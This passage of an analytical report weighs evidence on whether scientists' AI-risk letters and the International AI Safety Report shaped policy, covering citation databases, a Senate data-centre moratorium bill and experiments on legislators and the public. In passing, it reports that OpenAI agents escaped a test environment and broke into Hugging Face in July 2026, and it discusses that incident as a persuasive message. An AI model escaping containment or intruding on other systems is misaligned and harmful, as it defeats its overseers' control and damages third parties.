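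The table below ranks the kinds of evidence an evaluator is likely to find, from weakest to strongest. The order is a rule of thumb, since an unusually specific quotation could be stronger evidence than a comparison of badly matched countries.

| Indicator | What it would have to show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, news stories, invitations to speak | That people with power over a decision noticed, and then did something they had not planned | Famous signers, a dramatic incident, good publicity |
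| Organisers' and signers' claims of impact | That opponents, or officials with no reason to flatter, independently give the same account | Fundraising, pride, faulty memory |
| A mention or quotation by an official | That the official's position or the binding text changed along with the quotation | Justification of a decision already made |
| A policy change soon after the statement | That officials had no earlier plan, and that no incident or election explains the date | Organisers who time statements to coincide with decisions |
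| A policy that matches the request | That the match is on a specific, unusual point that the government had not already favoured | Vague requests, other groups with the same demand |
| New concepts in internal plans, staffing and risk registers | That the concept came from the scientists and altered what officials did | Officials learning from companies, incidents or other governments |
| Different decisions by similar governments | That the governments faced the same events and differed mainly in their contact with the scientists | Scientists concentrating on governments that were already sympathetic |
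| A drafting record that credits the scientists | That staff added, kept or removed a provision after reading the advice, and gave it as their reason | Polite acknowledgement, a sponsor who wanted the provision anyway |
| A record of a reversed decision | That officials had chosen another course, knew of the relevant incidents, and changed course because of the scientists | Little, if the record is complete and others confirm it |

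## Citations in laws, bills and official texts

Citations in official texts are the easiest sign of a statement's influence to find, because anyone can search for and count them. They are also one of the weaker kinds of evidence, because officials often cite advice to defend decisions they had already made. Companies and research groups now count millions of these citations, but their totals are easy to misread without knowing which documents they include.

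### How the databases count

The largest database, by its own account, is Overton, a commercial index launched in 2019. According to Overton, it holds more than 22 million documents from over 2,700 sources, with about 28 million citations of scholarly works and 10 million of other policy documents. Its software finds text that looks like a reference, searches for it in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and records a citation if there is a match.

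Overton defines "policy document" broadly, as a document "written primarily for or by policymakers" that a policy-focused organisation has published. This includes speeches, technical reports, and papers from think tanks and some campaign groups. A scientist's citation total therefore rises by one whether a law relies on their finding or a think-tank paper mentions it in passing.

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Only 7.7% contained a scholarly reference, and the share varied greatly by type of publisher.

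| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents with a scholarly reference |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Others, such as open repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that nearly half of the documents that cite research come from bodies other than governments. A scientist with a hundred policy citations may therefore have been cited mostly by think tanks and international secretariats, which can't pass laws.

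Murat and colleagues offer two explanations for the low figure for governments. Officials may use little research or not cite what they use, and the software may miss references because it works best on Western reference styles and papers with a digital identifier. English-language documents make up 67.1% of the index but contain 83.3% of the scholarly references. Using these data to compare how much attention the US and Chinese governments pay to scientists would partly measure differences in reference style. Documents about politics and law also cite less research than documents about health or the economy, so we should expect few scholarly references in an AI bill even if its drafters had read a lot of research.

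Estimates of how much research reaches policy depend heavily on the database used. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) used Overton and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of more than 18 million papers published between 2010 and 2019. Murat and colleagues describe an earlier study that used Altmetric and found a figure of 0.32% for papers published between 2000 and 2014. The two studies cover different years, but much of the gap probably comes from the number of policy documents in each database.

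These databases track open letters poorly. Most letters have no entry in a scholarly registry, and a legislator who quotes one in a bill does not add a reference list. The state lawmakers who adopted the phrase about pacing the frontier included no reference for the software to match. Scientific assessments are easier to track, but the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* have nearly the same title. Overton acknowledges in *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* that its software sometimes matches citations of a series with a repeated title to the wrong version. Staff at the United Nations University found that no single query could retrieve everything in the database that mentioned their institution.

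### Which research officials cite

In *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, Dorta-González (2025) looked for features that distinguish the papers officials cite. The sample was 149,557 articles published between 2014 and 2023 in political science journals on an Australian ranking. The articles averaged 0.21 policy citations each, according to Altmetric data. Dorta-González used a regression to estimate how policy citations vary with each feature when the other measured features stay the same.

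Academic citations had the strongest association with policy citations, with a standardised coefficient of 0.247. If one article is a standard deviation above another in academic citations, the model predicts it will be about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in policy citations, with both counts on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient was 0.057 for news mentions, 0.054 for blog mentions and slightly negative, at −0.040, for mentions on the social network X.

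Officials thus seem to cite work that other researchers already cite, and press coverage adds little. But all 19 features together explained only about 16% of the variation. The associations also may not be causal, since an urgent topic can attract journalists, researchers and officials alike. Dorta-González acknowledges this but still writes of the central role of scientific citations "in shaping policy decisions", although the study did not measure decisions. The study also covered journal articles, so it is a poor guide to how news coverage affects an open letter, which is written for the press.

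In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) studied 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations had cited. These organisations directly cited only 0.71% of the papers published since 2015, but 93.3% had an indirect link through chains of citations. Because of how the researchers define a link, the 93.3% figure is not evidence that nearly all science eventually reaches policy.

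One way to measure a paper's connection to policy is to count the links in the shortest citation path between the paper and a policy document, following citations in either direction. Suppose a UN agency cites paper A in 2020, and in 2022 a student publishes paper B, which cites A. Paper B is then two steps from policy, although nobody at the agency could have read it in 2020. Following citations in both directions connects almost any paper to almost any other, so a connection is almost no evidence of influence.

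Asatani and colleagues' findings about individual scientists are more useful. In climate modelling, 258 people, or 0.62% of the scientists whose work these organisations cited, accounted for 30% of the cited papers. Ninety-seven of them had also written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The researchers then matched 2,450 papers by the leading scientists with papers by others on nearly identical topics. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the leading scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others. The matching didn't test the papers' quality, so the leading scientists may have written better ones, but it seems likely that their connections helped.

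In data science and AI, the same 30% was spread over 3.5% of the scientists, who had no clear core of collaborators. However, the data end in 2023, and the safety reports and the UN Panel have since given a small group of AI scientists the kind of official role that climate modellers have had for decades. If officials now cite Bengio's papers more often, it may be because his appointments gave him access to governments, in which case the citations would not show what he achieved with that access.

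### Why a count says little about effect

Lee and Yoon (2026), in *The Selective Use of Physics Knowledge in Policy*, tried to separate visibility from influence. Among 757 policy documents that cite physics papers, those that cited more of them did not go on to receive more citations from other policy documents (the coefficient was 0.0005, indistinguishable from zero). Interdisciplinary physics papers were more likely to be cited in policy documents, but the documents that cited them were no more influential than the rest.

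This warning against counting references is sensible, but Lee and Yoon's measure of influence is itself a count of references. It still measures a kind of visibility, so a report that fifty think tanks cite would score very well even if every ministry ignored it.

Someone has to read a policy document to find out why it cites a study. In *Does citation matter?*, Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) did this for 86 documents on childhood obesity that the New South Wales government produced between 2000 and 2015. The documents mostly cited research to support an argument or a choice of solution. Often the researchers could not tell why a study was cited or whether it had affected the policy. They concluded that a citation showed the research was accessible and relevant, but did not always show that it had influenced anyone.

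The researchers also had to request 28% of the documents from the ministry because they were not publicly available. Of the 27 documents that cited peer-reviewed obesity research, only 21 were public, so an online index could have found at most 21 of the 27. The researchers did not look for cabinet briefings or internal minutes, which were probably confidential. Officials would be most likely to record in those papers that a study had changed someone's mind.

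Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in public comments to US agencies about AI. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit comments. They collected 2,664 substantive comments from 40 AI dockets at ten agencies. Comments from universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of business comments of the same length. Websites were the most common type of source overall, and 41.9% of research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review.

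These numbers describe what agencies received. Tran and colleagues say they do not know what effect the citations had on regulators, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. The research they review on other federal rules is mixed. Some political scientists have found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, especially from businesses, but large computational studies have found at best weak associations between what commenters ask for and what the final rules contain. In a survey, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, but officials would probably say that whether or not they acted on the comments.

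### A bill that quotes two of the statements

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate. The bill quotes two of the signed statements and proposes detailed rules, so readers can compare what the signers asked for with what the bill would do.

The bill opens with findings, which are facts and opinions offered as reasons for the law and do not oblige anyone to do anything. The first finding lists ten people as experts and industry leaders who have warned of catastrophic consequences. The second lists six calls for regulation or a pause. The last column below gives the rule in the bill closest in content to each entry, but the similarity is not evidence of where the rule came from.

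| Clause | Person or text | Content | Closest rule in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(A) | Elon Musk, xAI | AI will replace all jobs and is like "summoning the demon" | Protection for workers |
| 1(B) | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years; society may not be mature enough for AI's power | Protection for workers |
| 1(C) | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The AI revolution will be ten times bigger and faster than the industrial one | None in particular |
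| 1(D) | Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots | Protection for workers |
| 1(E) | Bill Gates | Humans "won't be needed for most things" | Protection for workers |
| 1(F) | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will automate most white-collar work within 18 months | Protection for workers |
| 1(G) | Jim Farley, Ford | AI will eliminate half of US white-collar jobs | Protection for workers |
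| 1(H) | Larry Ellison, Oracle | AI surveillance will keep citizens on their best behaviour | Federal approval of AI products, to protect privacy |
| 1(I) | Geoffrey Hinton | A 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes us out | Federal approval, to protect "the future of humanity" |
| 1(J) | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Is building a data centre the size of Manhattan | Halt to construction |
| 2(A) | Musk | Wanted regulatory oversight in 2018; would slow AI down if he could | Federal approval |
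| 2(B) | Hassabis | Would support a pause if other countries and companies joined | Export controls |
| 2(C) | Amodei | Would favour trying to slow down if other countries did | Export controls |
| 2(D) | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Wanted coordination among developers and global regulation | Export controls, loosely |
| 2(E) | 2023 pause letter | Laboratories should pause training for six months, or governments should impose a moratorium | Halt to construction, loosely |
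| 2(F) | 2025 superintelligence statement | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Federal approval, loosely |

Sanders's list makes sense as a case against billionaires, but it is a rather odd record of expert opinion. Only two of the sixteen entries are collective statements. The other fourteen are about individuals, mostly wealthy executives, and Sanders gives a net worth for five of them. Six of the first ten entries are about jobs. Hinton is the only person in the list whom Sanders presents as a scientist rather than as the head of a company. The entries for Bezos and Zuckerberg describe their business plans and contain no warnings. Sanders does not mention the 2023 extinction-risk statement, the red-lines call or the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition had come out seven weeks earlier.

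The main rule would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very dense racks of servers, whatever its use, so a large new supercomputer for weather forecasting would probably count. The halt would end only when Congress had expressly lifted it and had passed laws that meet three conditions. Under those laws, the federal government would approve AI products before release, workers would share in the economic gains, and new data centres would not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or be built without the consent of local communities.

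The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report with eleven kinds of information about each data centre, including its water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but nothing about which AI models a company trains there. Under a separate section, the Secretary of Commerce would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

Neither statement's main request appears in the bill. Under the U.S. Senate text, a company could keep training systems more powerful than GPT-4 in its existing data centres. Congress could end the halt without asking any scientists whether the technology was safe. A company would need federal approval when it releases a product, after building the system. That requirement would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

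### The sponsors' case

The sponsors can reasonably reply that the letter's signers did ask governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories would not pause, and the laboratories did not pause. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes this request and presents the bill as "a reasonable pause" in AI development. The press release names Bengio and Russell among the signers, whereas the bill names Musk and the co-founders of Apple and Pinterest. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez could add that training more powerful models takes ever more computing power, and that an inspector can find a building site far more easily than a training run. On this view, they kept the letter's aim and chose a more practical way to reach it.

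That may well be how the sponsors see it, but local moratoriums are a more obvious source for the idea, and Sanders could have copied them without knowing about the 2023 letter. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders also reported that more than 100 local communities had already enacted moratoriums on data centres, and that 12 states were considering statewide ones. The conditions about electricity bills and local consent, and the required reports on water use and noise, address complaints from people who live near data centres. The signers of the two statements had not asked for any of these measures.

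Both collective statements could be deleted from the findings without changing anything else in the bill, because no later clause refers to them. The quotations are therefore weak evidence that the statements influenced Sanders, though they may still have done so, since people often leave their real reasons out of a bill. For the halt to construction, the use of the statements looks symbolic in Carol Weiss's sense, because Sanders cites expert authority for a measure that others had already proposed for different reasons.

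The case for influence is better for two other rules, federal approval of AI products and a ban on chip exports to countries with weak AI laws. Neighbours who object to a noisy data centre don't usually demand either, but someone who believes that AI threatens everyone and that no country will slow down alone might demand both. So expert warnings may have changed how Sanders understands the problem, which would be conceptual use. Even then it would be hard to credit the open letters, because the export controls are closer to what Hassabis and Amodei said in early 2026 than to either statement. A dated drafting memo could settle the matter. If it showed that staff began with a halt to AI training, taken from the letter, and switched to data centres because those are easier to inspect, the use would be instrumental.

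For now, the question concerns one senator's reasoning, as the introduced text lists no other senator as a sponsor. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and a bill in committee does not change policy. Its introduction alone would therefore not be leverage, even if the whole bill had been based on the letter.

### The safety report on government websites

Governments have publicized the *International AI Safety Report* heavily. In a press release before the 2025 Paris summit, the UK government, which had commissioned the report, said the first full edition would "become the global handbook on AI safety". This shows only that the government approved of a project it had commissioned itself.

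The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduces the report's second edition to Australian readers in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The page names Australia's representative on the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and four Australian organisations that contributed. A page like this may help officials find the report, but it contains no information about what any official did with it. The page is dated 3 February 2025, a year before the edition it describes, presumably by mistake. A researcher who collected such pages automatically would therefore record Australia's response as earlier than the report itself.

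Automatic tracking can also lead to a more serious error, which is recording a report as a policy. Digital Policy Alert, a service that records changes in technology policy around the world, lists the first edition as a policy that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology "adopted" on 29 January 2025. It classifies the report as a "design requirement" for AI development, even though its own summary describes the report as "without recommending specific policies". Anyone using this database to count British design requirements would wrongly credit Bengio and his colleagues with one.

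*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release distributed by PR Newswire for the report's second edition, stated that the report's findings "will inform discussions" at India's summit later that month. This was a prediction about future use, made by people with an interest in its coming true. To check it, someone would have to compare drafts of the summit's declaration from before and after the delegates had seen the report.

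It helps to sort citations by purpose. Some only add prestige to a text that would be the same without them. Others support a claim, as when a ministry cites the safety report to show that models can help with cyberattacks. A few may identify the source of a provision, where drafters took a rule, definition or threshold from the cited text.

| Official text | What it cites or borrows | Kind of use | What would be stronger evidence |
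|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214, second finding | The pause letter and the superintelligence statement | Evidence for the claim that experts have called for a pause | A draft that began with a halt to AI training |
| UK press release, January 2025 | The first full safety report | Decoration | A British decision that officials changed after reading it |
| Australian department's page | The second safety report | Decoration, or simply an announcement | An Australian rule or programme that relies on a finding in it |
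| State lawmakers' text, September 2026 | A phrase from the company employees' letter | Decoration | A bill that funds or requires tools for pacing |

None of these four is the source of a provision, but four texts are not a representative sample, so they can't support a conclusion about the safety reports or the signed statements as a whole. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often official documents cite either of them. Claims that governments cite the reports widely, or hardly at all, therefore rest on examples people happened to notice.

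### What a useful count would involve

A proper count would start with a fixed set of documents, such as every AI bill, national AI strategy, parliamentary or congressional paper and summit declaration that a chosen group of governments produced in 2025 and 2026. The set would have to include documents that cite no scientists, because otherwise the count could not show how common citation is. Software could find the mentions, but people would have to judge whether the writer relied on the safety report or only praised it. Two people would classify each mention independently, since they would probably disagree about many of them.

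A citation search would probably give disappointing results for the safety reports by Bengio and his colleagues, even if the reports matter a great deal. They recommend no policies, so drafters have no rules to copy from them, and almost every accurate citation will support a factual claim. The exceptions to look for are small and technical, such as a legislature adopting a report's definition of general-purpose AI or requiring developers to test for a danger first described there. One such borrowing would be stronger evidence of influence than dozens of admiring mentions.

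Even a complete count of citations would only show which texts have earlier drafts worth reading. If a citation first appears in the final draft and nothing else has changed, somebody probably added it for show, but if it arrives in the same draft as a new rule, it deserves a closer look. Enacted laws are the best place to begin, because legislatures keep each version of a bill and the final text is binding. California's SB 53, for example, cites an expert report on frontier AI, and a researcher can compare that report with the law clause by clause.

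## Experiments on lawmakers and the public

Researchers can measure the effect of expert advice directly by choosing at random which lawmakers receive it, whereas comparing drafts of a law only gives clues about why a clause changed. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with any of the signed AI statements, but researchers have tested related messages on legislators, mayors and the public. Their results give some idea of what a statement could achieve.

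### Legislators and mayors

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment they ran with an AI think tank in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some legislators, chosen at random, received expert information with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only a description of the think tank and a link to its website.

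Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. According to their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%, so the two had about the same effect. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 legislators in the control group had engaged (an invented figure), about 13 in 100 would have engaged with either of the other emails.

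Expert information and good anecdotes can therefore both get a legislator's attention. But clicks don't show that policy will change, since a legislator could read the fact sheet and still vote against AI bills. Part of the increase may have come from the links themselves, because a story about a wrongful arrest is more interesting than an organisation's home page. Legislators in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, so the same emails would probably get less engagement in 2026, now that states such as California have AI safety laws.

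Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research findings changed what governments did. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities and studied 1,818 mayors who attended its 2016 convention. They invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether the municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32% were, and attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points.

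Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so 100 invitations produced about four extra adoptions. Of the mayors who attended and later sent letters, roughly 32 out of every 42 would have sent them anyway. An evaluator who had no control group and credited the session with every matching policy would have overstated its effect about fourfold.

The experiment is good evidence that experts can influence a government by telling its leader what research has found. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, while limits on AI training would cost powerful companies a great deal and require enforcement. The mayors also heard about a remedy with measured benefits, whereas AI scientists mostly warn of events that have not happened yet. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. That would be encouraging for the organisers of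 signed statements, which usually contain a recommendation and very little evidence.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up about $36 each from an experimental budget to see a study's results. They then moved their estimates towards the findings, and further when the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimates. This slightly favours scientific assessments over open letters, since officials who care about sample sizes presumably also notice when a text contains no data.

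Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, has run experiments in a Southern US state legislature, which he did not name. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he met about 75 legislators and briefed them on real bills, using random assignment to see how the information changed their positions. The Center concludes that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If so, scientists might do better to brief the member others consult about AI than to write to everyone. Cue-taking also makes such experiments harder to interpret, because when briefed legislators pass on what they learned, their unbriefed colleagues change too, and comparing the two groups understates the effect.

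### Extinction warnings and the public

Most experiments on AI warnings have used members of the public, who are much easier to recruit than mayors. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest ones, run at the University of Zurich between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the common criticism that texts like the 2023 extinction-risk statement distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts on a single topic, either catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

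Reading the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. These shifts are small, and on a ten-point version of the question the effect was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction, but the third experiment showed no such drop.

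This is reassuring for the signers, because a warning that crowded out concern about present harms could have reduced support for laws already under consideration. But the participants read news headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times. Hoes and Gilardi therefore tested the effect of alarming news, and we can't tell from their results how much a scientist's signature adds.

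Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a smaller experiment with 1,200 Americans, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford and funded by Lightspeed Grants. Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was fearful, one was hopeful about ways to reduce the risks, and one mixed the two. Among those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency, with no significant differences between them.

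The fearful article also increased support the most for a six-month pause on some AI development, close to what the 2023 pause letter had demanded. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether the letter's kind of argument wins support for its request. But the study used only one article for each tone, so something other than the emotion could explain the differences. The study's author admits testing too many things without robust hypotheses, and Roniger found it hard to draw solid recommendations from the results.

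In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about existential risk were the least compelling of those they tested, which looks much worse for the signers. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best. Adults under 25 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes.

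This method ranks messages against each other but does not measure whether any of them changes minds. If a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to contact their representative and a message about extinction would persuade 20, the extinction message would rank lower even though it also persuaded people. So the result is compatible with Roniger's. It suggests that a campaigner with room for only one message should choose jobs or children, and Senator Sanders may have thought the same when he filled the findings of his data-centre bill with warnings about jobs. But voters who are worried about jobs may ask for something quite different from the ban on superintelligence that the signers want.

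Trippenbach and colleagues also found that, for jobs and children, messages describing a tangible risk did better than appeals to consensus. That is a bad sign for open letters, which rely mainly on consensus. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail.

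In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested expert concern as a message in its own right. In a pilot, 100 people each read one of four texts about AI risk, one of which was about experts' concerns. Of those who read that text, 80% said it had made them more concerned, and results did not differ significantly between the four texts. The study cannot support Wilson's conclusion that public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable", because it had no control group, 20 of the participants were friends and relatives, and the survey asked people whether the text had affected them, which encourages them to say yes out of politeness.

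### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares surveys of the audience from before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

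The median makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. The median can therefore jump by 20 points if a few people near the middle move up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times.

Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates, and the group's mean rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are very small, but it makes sense that an argument would most affect people who are hearing it for the first time.

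Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the exact sentence of the 2023 extinction-risk statement. Agreement was already 93% before the event and rose to 96%, so it had little room to increase. The researchers acknowledge that people who go to a lecture with that title aren't typical, and that some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The study also had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker.

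### Warnings by company leaders and a real incident

In a dial test, participants show their moment-to-moment reactions by turning a dial as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, participants heard a script saying they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

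For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's escaped agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people no longer saw the warnings about future risks as fearmongering, and that the new script worked with both conservatives and liberals.

If this is right, the incident persuaded people whom the warnings had failed to persuade, which strengthens the rival explanation for any AI law passed after July 2026. But the evidence is thin. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores, or name a sponsor, though the document reads like advice to a client who wants regulation. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds, any of which could have helped. For example, the firm dropped the claim that AI makes people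 dumber and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction.

It also matters who delivers the warning. Altman sells the technology he warns about, and conservatives who distrust him might listen to a retired general or a university scientist. Scientists may be most persuasive when they explain an incident. A better test would give everyone the account of the break-in, add a scientist's explanation for a random half, and measure whether the explanation made a difference.

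Engagious also found that first-round participants supported six policy measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Its recommended measures include government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to shut systems down in a crisis. If voters want these measures anyway, a government that adopts them to please voters may not have been influenced by the scientists' warnings about extinction.

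### Trust in AI scientists

A statement signed by scientists should work better if people trust the scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of American adults to rate scientists in different fields from 1 to 5. Their February 2025 survey of 1,716 people covered AI scientists and scientists in general. The ratings of climate scientists come from November 2023.

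| Mean rating, 1 to 5 (higher is more favourable) | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all items combined | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans regard AI scientists as fairly competent but do not particularly trust them, and they worry most about the unintended consequences of AI research. This may not make the signers less persuasive. The survey treated AI scientists as one group, so it doesn't show whether people view those who build the most powerful systems differently from those who want to stop such systems from being built. Someone who already suspects that AI research will have bad side effects may also be more willing to believe an AI scientist who says so.

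The small gap between liberals and conservatives is more encouraging for the signers, because views of AI scientists are less partisan than views of climate scientists. More recently, in July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found little partisan difference in concern about AI, with 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats seeing it as at least somewhat risky for society. But the parties differed more on regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

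### Messages about scientific consensus

Climate campaigners have long tried to persuade people by telling them how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The theory behind this is the gateway belief model, in which people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to accept their view, and then more likely to support action. This is one of the best-known strategies in climate communication. Researchers still debate why it works, and Americans remain divided about climate change despite years of such messages.

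Researchers have applied the model to AI's benefits rather than its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments with hypotheses registered in advance. Reading a consensus message made people perceive more agreement among scientists. Those who perceived more agreement had more favourable beliefs about AI and felt more hope, which in turn was associated with more support for AI research. The experiments randomised only who read the message, so the later links are less certain. People who feel hopeful about AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

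Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of a consensus message about AI's dangers. One difficulty would be choosing the message, because AI researchers disagree widely about extinction, whereas climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is causing warming. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%, while the mean was 16.2%. A truthful message could therefore say that half of researchers put the chance at 5% or less, which some readers would find comforting and others terrifying.

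The 2023 extinction-risk statement avoids this problem because it gives no probability. An experimenter could show participants the statement and tell a random half who signed it, which would isolate the effect of the signatures. This experiment would be cheap, but no one appears to have run it.

### Duration, votes and old news

In the table below, only Hjort and colleagues measured an effect after more than a few weeks. Most of the others asked their questions within minutes of delivering the message.

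| Study | Participants | Control group | When researchers measured the outcome | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | About 7,300 state legislators | Yes | Up to a webinar in December 2021 | Academics with an AI think tank |
| Hjort and colleagues, main experiment | 1,818 mayors | Yes | 15 to 24 months later | Academics with several research funds |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people recruited online | Yes | Same sitting | University of Zurich academics |
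| Roniger | 1,200 Americans | Yes | Same sitting | Master's student with a grant |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans from online panels | No | Same sitting | Staff of advocacy and campaign bodies |
| Wilson | 100 people, a fifth of them friends and relatives | No | Same sitting | An advocate of AI outreach |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a lecture | No | Same evening | The moderator and the speaker |
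| Engagious | Focus groups of undisclosed size | No | During the session | Research firm with an undisclosed sponsor |

Opinions about AI can change a good deal over a few months even without an experiment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. An effect of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale could easily fade or be hard to detect amid that much change. Opposition to local data centres also rose from 49% to 61% between the two waves. A campaign that had surveyed people in March and July without a control group could have claimed credit for that 12-point rise.

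None of these researchers measured votes on AI policy, by citizens or by legislators. Answering a survey carries no risk, while a legislator who votes for AI regulation may lose donors or annoy party leaders. Participants in most of these experiments also heard only one side, whereas in politics opponents reply. Engagious tested a script by AI optimists and found it weak, but a well-funded industry campaign would probably produce a stronger one.

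Experiments also detect less of a statement's effect when more people have already heard of it. Suppose, for illustration, that hearing about a statement for the first time raises a person's concern by 10 points, and that hearing about it again adds nothing. If 60% of the public has already heard of it, the statement has raised average concern by 6 points. An experimenter who now shows it to a random group will find a difference of only 4 points, because only the remaining 40% can still be affected. If 90% have heard of it, the statement has raised average concern by 9 points, but the experimenter will find a difference of only 1 point.

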